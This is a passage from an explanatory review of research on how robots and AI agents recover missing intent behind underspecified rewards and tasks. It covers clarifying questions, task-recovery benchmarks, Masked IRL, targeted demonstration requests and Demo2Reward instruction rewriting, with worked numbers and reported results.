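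Gallego argues that the oracle is useful even if its builder must already know what is dangerous, because recognising a bad event is easier than writing a rule to prevent it. That is plausible for a broken vase, which anyone can identify, but less so for gradual wear on a motor. In these experiments the oracle had direct access to the hidden score, which no real author could give it.

The rules also cover only failures that have already happened, so a physical robot would have to hit a vase before the rules covered hitting vases. This matters little in a simulator, provided that the simulator represents the harm. Whoever wrote the task description could then add the learned rules to it and have a model write a new reward, although Gallego did not try this.

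## Getting the missing intent by asking and by showing

The warnings in Gallego's experiments come only after an agent has done something dangerous. A person can also supply missing intent before anyone deploys a robot, by answering questions or demonstrating the task. Most of the experiments on questions involve agents that act on a request directly, without a reward function, so their results apply to rewards only by analogy. The experiments on demonstrations do involve learning or adjusting a reward.

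### What makes a question worth asking

A system that asks about missing intent has to detect the gap, choose a question and use the answer. Richter and Papadakis's simulated system failed to detect a gap whenever all its drafts filled it in the same wrong way.

For the second step, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, work out what a question is worth. If someone requests a picture of a family having breakfast, an assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table, and the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. The value of a question is

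(expected result of the best action after hearing the answer) − (expected result of the best action now)

The cabinet's owner may want the robot to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a 90% probability to the handle and that pulling the right part scores 1 point. If pulling the wrong part scores 0, the expected score is 0.9 without asking and 1 after asking, so asking adds 0.1. If pulling the wrong part instead loses 10 points because of damage, pulling the handle averages −0.1, and the best choice without asking is to leave the door shut for 0 points. Asking now adds 1 point, although the model's uncertainty hasn't changed.

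M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions for image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed some details, and rewarded the model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the model could ask one question per missing detail. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. In a study with 76 people, the trained model produced closer matches to a target picture and needed fewer questions.

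But when the trained models could decide for themselves when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

### Recovering a task through conversation

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested whether assistants can find out which task a user has in mind. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's real task and how much of it the user has worked out so far. The assistant sees only the conversation, and at each turn it either continues the conversation or commits to carrying out the task.

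After each turn, the researchers had the assistant rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation. Its score was

1.5 × rank − 0.02 × number of turns

where rank runs from 0, if the assistant put the real task last, to 1, if it put it first. Moving the real task up one place therefore earns about 0.11 points, so an extra turn pays for itself if it moves the task up by a fifth of a place on average.

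In one of the vaguest requests, a simulated shopper who wanted a toy excavator began with "I need something to keep him busy". For requests like this, 14 models ranked the right task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computing tasks, compared with 7% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 usually committed within about two turns. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which probably hurt their performance.

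Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant, who found the right product 48% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 22%, because the people received more concrete requests and only for five products. On those products, the best model, GLM-5.1, scored 37% and the typical model about 25%. The people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be chance, since the standard errors are 6 and 7 points, but their lead over the typical model is too large for that. The lead also varied by product. Most models identified the dog treats more often than people did, but almost none ever identified the travel mug.

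The researchers then gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and asked them to guess the product. The typical score rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could evidently interpret good answers but had not asked the questions needed to get them.

Reinforcement learning helped one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, more with avoiding confident errors than with finding the task. After training, it picked the right product 24% of the time, up from 15%, while the share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong fell from 53% to 19%. Fewer confident errors would be useful in a model that writes rewards, because it could flag a default as a guess.

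### Removing information on purpose

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in longer jobs for software agents. They took tasks that agents could already do and removed one or two pieces of information: part of the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file location, or background context. They then ran agents on each version to see whether the missing information mattered, and kept 285 versions. In one condition, the agent could ask questions of a simulated user who knew what was missing.

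The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The full code-repair descriptions cover a slightly different mix of tasks, which may be why one score with questions is higher than the original.

| Task and model | Full description | Information removed | Removed, but may ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
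| Tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Tool use, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| Code repair, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Code repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily asked questions when using tools but hardly ever did when repairing code, although missing information hurt its performance in both. A missing constraint is the gap most like an omission in a reward. When a constraint was missing, asking questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success from 37% to 78% in tool-use tasks but left it at 50% in simulated office work.

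Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase can do more harm than a deletion. An agent that reads "the file" often picks one confidently, whereas an agent with no file mentioned may ask which one to use. This seems to contradict the idea that omissions are the hardest gaps to notice. The agent probably notices this one because it can't start work without a file, whereas a robot can train without a penalty for spilling.

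People also have limited patience for questions. When the prompt described the user as waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and gained 25.6 points in partial progress. When it described a busy executive, the model asked 124 and gained 16.7. The first 124 questions or so therefore helped much more than the rest, but someone about to spend hours training a robot may still find the less useful ones worth answering.

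### A household agent that learns to ask

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ask-to-Act, a task closer to robotics. A user tells a simulated household robot to "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but the home contains several cups. The robot has to explore the home to find them and ask yes-or-no questions about colour, type, location or size until it knows which one to bring.

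The trained agent acts directly, but its training used a generated reward. Llama 3, which was given the correct cup, listed the steps of each task and the sequences of questions that would identify it. The agent earned points for finishing, for each step and for each useful question, and lost points for wasting time or asking more questions than allowed.

| Reward used in training | Success in new homes | Success with new kinds of ambiguity |
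|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task only | 0% | 0% |
| Steps of the task | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Steps and useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |

An agent rewarded only for finishing the task never learned to ask questions. In principle, a reward for bringing the right cup could teach an agent to ask which cup is meant, but an untrained agent almost never completes the whole chain of actions, so it never discovers that asking helps. The successful agent asked about 2.6 times as many questions as it needed, and Ramrakhya and colleagues found that tighter limits on questions lowered its success rate.

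These questions settle only which object the user means. The agent can't ask whether spilling matters, because the permitted question forms don't allow it. Ask-to-Act also depends on the agent asking after it has seen the cups. A language model that writes a reward has to either ask before the robot has encountered anything or wait until a first policy has been trained and ask about what that policy did.

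### Why words and demonstrations need each other

A demonstration avoids some of these problems because the person doesn't have to put the requirement into words. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. But several rewards can usually explain the same movement, so a demonstration also leaves the intended reward underspecified.

Suppose someone guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee past a laptop, and says "Stay away". The instruction doesn't specify what to stay away from. The path bends around the laptop and towards a person sitting nearby, so it could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or take curved paths. Comparing this path with the shortest one shows which of these the speaker meant.

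| Distance to | Shortest path | Demonstrated path |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 cm | 40 cm |
| Person | 60 cm | 45 cm |
| Table | 20 cm | 20 cm |

Avoiding the laptop is the only interpretation that fits both the words and the path, since the words rule out staying close to the person and the path rules out avoiding the person or the table.

*Masked IRL* automates this reasoning. GPT-5 receives the instruction, along with two lists of coordinates, one for the demonstration and one for the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. It rewrites "Stay away" as "Stay away from the laptop", and if several readings fit, it returns them all. GPT-4o then creates a mask by marking each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These numbers include the positions of the robot's hand, the laptop and the person.

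The final step trains a neural network to produce the reward from the scene and the instruction. One part of its loss, the quantity that training reduces, makes the demonstrated paths likely under the reward:

L_IRL = −Σ log p(path | instruction), where p is proportional to e^(total reward of the path)

The other part makes the reward ignore whatever the mask marks as irrelevant. For each such number, the system adds random noise and measures how much the reward r changes:

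L_mask = Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(scene with number j changed) − r(scene)|

Here mⱼ is the mark for number j. If shifting the person's position changes the reward from 0.8 to 0.5, L_mask increases by 0.3. Shifting the laptop adds nothing, because its mark is 1. The full loss is L_IRL + λ × L_mask, where λ sets how strictly the reward must follow the mask.

### What the mask saves and what it loses

The researchers compared this with two baselines, one that gives the network the instruction but no mask, and one that deletes the irrelevant numbers by setting them to zero. They measured how often each learned reward picked the better of two paths according to the true preference. On average, the network without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as Masked IRL, and deletion needed up to a third more. Deletion did poorly with GPT-4o's masks because the network can't recover a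 wrongly deleted number, whereas demonstrations can outweigh a penalty.

Those comparisons used clear instructions. To make ambiguous ones, the researchers left out either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. With the clarified instructions, 71% of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 53% for ambiguous instructions and 79% for clear ones. The rewards trained on clarified instructions also ranked paths better, but this result somewhat overstates the benefit because GPT-5 clarified the instructions five times and the researchers trained on the most accurate round. A user couldn't have identified that round without already knowing the answers.

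Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. With Masked IRL, the gap between the chosen path and the best available one was 45% smaller than without a mask.

In the simulated preferences, each of five features, such as distance from the laptop or the tilt of the mug, had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, so all the features that mattered were equally important. The ambiguous instructions involved only one feature at a time. The experiments therefore don't test whether the method can recover an unusual trade-off.

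A more basic concern is that the method can discourage the network from learning requirements the instruction omits. The mask follows the instruction, so after "Stay away from the laptop" an accurate mask marks the mug's tilt as irrelevant. If the person also kept the mug upright to avoid spilling coffee, the loss penalises the network for learning that, even though the demonstration showed it. The network may still learn it from the demonstrations if λ is small, but the method is designed to resolve unclear wording rather than to find unstated requirements.

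### Asking for a particular demonstration

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for those unmentioned requirements in the demonstrations. In their example, someone concentrates on keeping a cup upright and avoiding collisions, and moves the cup past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

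In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates a certain path is proportional to

e^(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ measures a feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop, θ is how much that feature matters to the person, and β is how carefully the person attended to it. Only the product of β and θ affects the path. If β is zero, a vital feature looks the same as an irrelevant one.

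The ASQ system looks at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup's tilt stays between 2 and 3 degrees while its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, the person was probably controlling the tilt but not the distance. Degrees and centimetres aren't comparable, so ASQ simulates robots that do and don't take each feature into account, and records how much variation each kind produces. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations. The robot names these features ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests more demonstrations.

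When ASQ learns the reward from the new demonstrations, it uses a high β for the named features and a low β for the others. For the original demonstrations, it uses a low β for the named features and a high β for the rest. In simulations with ten original demonstrations and up to five new ones, ASQ recovered the true reward better than requests about random features did whenever a single feature had been neglected.

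Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, a participant heard the robot name the neglected feature, watched it perform the task with its current reward, or got no guidance. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two conditions made it worse by 0.016 and 0.018.

Much of that small gain came from knowing what the person was attending to. Without the special weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Participants found the three conditions about equally demanding. Five preferred the explanation, five watching the robot, and two no guidance.

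The participants knew all four goals beforehand, and the robot always named the right feature. The study therefore tests whether a prompt helps people teach a requirement they already have in mind, not whether it would remind them of one they had forgotten. The second question matters more for underspecified descriptions.

ASQ can also name only features on a prepared list. In a test with irrelevant objects on the table, GPT-5.2 first removed the features it classed as unimportant to a typical person. This spares the user pointless questions but reintroduces the model's defaults. A user with an unusual concern about the fruit bowl would never be asked about it. And if the furniture forces every demonstration to pass the laptop at a similar distance, ASQ may treat that distance as a deliberate choice.

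Giving more demonstrations is hard for someone who has just struggled to give good ones. As an extension, *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests naming the uncertain features and asking whether they matter before requesting any demonstrations. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks the person to choose between two behaviours instead of giving new demonstrations, and explains which feature to look at. The questions resemble those in EARS, except that a person answers them. In simulation, targeting the uncertain features improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the targeting and the explanations led to better rewards.

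### Rewriting the instruction to fit demonstrations

Demonstrations can also correct the task description itself. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) present Demo2Reward, which corrects the instruction given to a vision-language model that takes a video of a robot and outputs a reward of 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. With a plain instruction, such models often report success too early, for instance when the robot has picked up a can but not yet put it down. A policy trained on that reward learns only to pick up the can.

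The user provides a few demonstrations, three in simulation and ten for a real robot, and labels each moment as finished or unfinished. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration and some of the first model's mistakes, and rewrites the instruction. The system keeps the new version if it scores higher on

(share of unfinished moments judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of finished moments judged correctly)

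and repeats this 100 times. For the can, the original instruction gave a reward at 26.1% of unfinished moments and recognised every finished one, for a score of 0.749. The final version gave no false rewards but recognised only 68.8% of finished moments, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that never gave any reward would score 1, so the search can easily get stuck there, and Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times from different starting points. The factor of 0.01 is itself a trade-off, between missed successes and false ones, and the researchers set it for every task.

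With this caution, success rates rose by up to 40% on simulated tasks, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as one trained with a hand-made success check.

Some of the rewritten instructions contain requirements that nobody intended. One original instruction was to push a mug under a coffee machine. The rewritten version also requires a visible green dot near the spout, probably a marker that the simulator draws at the goal. Another rewritten instruction, for closing a box with its cover, requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table. Policies trained with these instructions still did well in the same simulator, but the mug instruction would never produce a reward in a kitchen without the green dot. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method can overfit to its few demonstrations.

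The labels can convey exactly when a door counts as open, which a description rarely does, but they convey much less about how to open it. Every demonstration ends in success, and the only negative examples are moments before the end, so no example shows a mug that reaches the machine after spilling half its coffee.

### What each method costs and which gaps it can fill

| Method | What the user provides | Omission | Vague term | Missing trade-off |
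|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | A short answer to each | Only if the model thinks to ask | Yes | Only if the questions compare outcomes |
| *Masked IRL* | An instruction and about five to ten demonstrations per preference | No, and the mask may hide it | Yes, for a missing object or relation | Untested |
| Targeted demonstrations | About ten demonstrations, then a few on request | Only if the feature is on the list | Yes, by example | Possibly, since it learns weights |
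| Demo2Reward | Three to ten demonstrations with labels | Only if it shows in the finished state | Yes, for what counts as finished | No |

People can answer a question in seconds without any equipment. A demonstration took participants in Merker and colleagues' study about 16 seconds, but they needed a robot in front of them with an arm they could move by hand. Demonstration also doesn't suit every task, since a person can't guide a humanoid through a sprint and shouldn't demonstrate a near miss with a child.

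People can convey trade-offs better by demonstrating them, or at least by choosing between options, than by describing them. They find it hard to say how many centimetres of clearance are worth a second of delay, but every path they demonstrate implies some answer. Several demonstrations in which clearance and speed conflict would narrow down that answer, provided the person was attending to both.

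Asking and showing can each reveal an omitted requirement only if it comes up somehow. A demonstration covers only the situation where it takes place, much as inverse reward design gets no information about lava from a map without any. A question can go beyond that situation. An afternoon of demonstrations would not reveal that the neighbour works nights and sleeps during the day, but a model could use the fact that robots are noisy to ask whether anyone sleeps nearby.
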